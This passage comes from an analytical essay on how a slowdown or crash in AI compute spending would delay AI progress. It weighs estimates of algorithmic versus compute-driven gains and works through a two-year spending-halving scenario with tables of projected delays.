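where k is a constant. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, everything on the right-hand side now grows in proportion to compute. Halve the growth of compute, and the growth of the time horizon halves as well.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own plans for spending on compute up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. The delays are long:

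| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years. OpenAI's plans assumed money would stay plentiful, so these delays don't include the effects of a crash, which could slow compute growth sooner and by more.

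To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large versions of two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Algorithms barely change within a family, so any difference should come from compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, as the model requires, but the line flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer, and the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two families are limited evidence.

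These dates are outdated because they assume that the time horizon doubles every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the best public models can now do 27-hour tasks and that pace continues, they will be able to do a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in the autumn of 2027. The earlier paper gave a date of 2029, even without any slowdown. Progress could still be proportional to compute if compute has also been growing faster.

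The most doubtful assumption is that research depends only on compute. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model and let OpenAI's staff keep growing by 60% a year, halving the growth of compute cut progress by about 45%, slightly less than the original 50%. They also rule out a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own algorithms at an accelerating rate without more chips. If such a loop started, the forecast would no longer apply.

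### Progress from better algorithms

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

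Some of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). So capability can rise a long way without a better first stage, although reinforcement learning also uses compute.

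Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because the training run that produces a model may be fairly small, while the experiments researchers ran to learn how to do it used far more compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments.

Outside researchers have tried to measure how much algorithms contribute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and separates the effect of extra training compute from that of better software. According to Epoch AI's summary of the result, the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later.

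Other estimates differ widely. An earlier paper by Ho and other colleagues found a factor of about three a year for 2012 to 2023, and Whitfill and colleagues found 3.5. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. It measures how little compute a later developer needs to match an existing model. Later developers can copy methods and train on a stronger model's answers, so the higher figures are a poor guide to how fast the leaders could advance with fewer chips.

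Algorithms are also hard to separate from compute because many new methods only give large gains in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that saves 10% in a small run but quadruples efficiency in a run 100,000 times larger. A researcher with only small runs might reject it. Davidson thinks this matters little for whether AI could speed up its own development, based on his guess about how companies measure progress. It could matter more in a long crash, since companies might stop making their training runs larger.

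### If capital spending halved for two years

A simple calculation shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose AI compute has been doubling every year because spending grows 43% a year and each dollar buys 40% more computing power than the year before (1.43 × 1.4 ≈ 2). Then suppose a crash cuts spending in half and holds it there for two years, while chips keep improving.

If companies bought 100 units of compute in the last year of the boom, they buy 70 in the first year of the crash and 98 in the second, instead of 200 and 400. But they still have their older chips, so if chips last six years, their total compute rises from 197 units to 356. That is 1.8-fold growth in two years, compared with fourfold without the crash. If chips last only three years, total compute grows 1.5-fold.

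The effect on AI progress depends on how much researchers need the missing compute:

| What drives progress | Delay after two years, if chips last six years | If chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, because better algorithms also depend on it | 14 months | 17 months |
| Mostly algorithms, and research slows when compute is short | 7 months | 8 months |
| Mostly algorithms, and research does not slow | 4 months | 5 months |

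The first row follows Whitfill and colleagues. If chips last six years, compute doubles only 0.85 times in two years instead of twice, so AI progresses at 43% of its usual speed. After two years, it has made about ten months' worth of progress and is 14 months behind where it would otherwise have been.

The last row assumes that the sixfold yearly gain Ho and colleagues estimated continues through the crash. A sixfold gain is equivalent to about 2.6 doublings of compute, so algorithms and chips together normally provide 3.6 doublings a year, or 7.2 in two years. The crash reduces that to 6.0, which is 84% of normal.

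For the middle row, research needs both people and compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

At the end of the second year, researchers have 45% of the compute they would have had without the crash. If the number of researchers stays the same as it would have been, they work at 0.45^0.45, or 70%, of the speed they would have reached. Their average speed over the two years is about 84% of what it would have been. The exponents are rough guesses, and a higher one for compute would lengthen the delay.

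AI keeps improving in all three rows, but the length of the delay depends mostly on whether algorithmic research slows down when compute does. That matters much more than how long chips last, and more than how much of past progress came from algorithms, which is what people usually argue about. Even if algorithms supplied most of the recent gains, as Kaplan reports, a crash would still delay progress by 14 months under the first row's assumptions, because the next round of algorithms would arrive late too.

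Recent evidence is mixed on how much AI research depends on compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to help from AI. That would make compute for experiments less of a bottleneck. But Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up after adjusting for the growth of Anthropic's research compute. Both estimates are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A laboratory that replaces human researchers with AI may also become more dependent on compute, because the AI needs chips to run.

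The calculation also assumes that research keeps its share of the compute. A laboratory that lost customers in a crash could give the chips that had served them to its researchers, and progress would barely slow. A laboratory running out of cash might instead cut research first, since customers pay for today's models. OpenAI is more exposed to this risk than Google because it needs new money from investors every year. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they divide their compute. If others follow the proposal, outsiders may be able to see these choices as companies make them.
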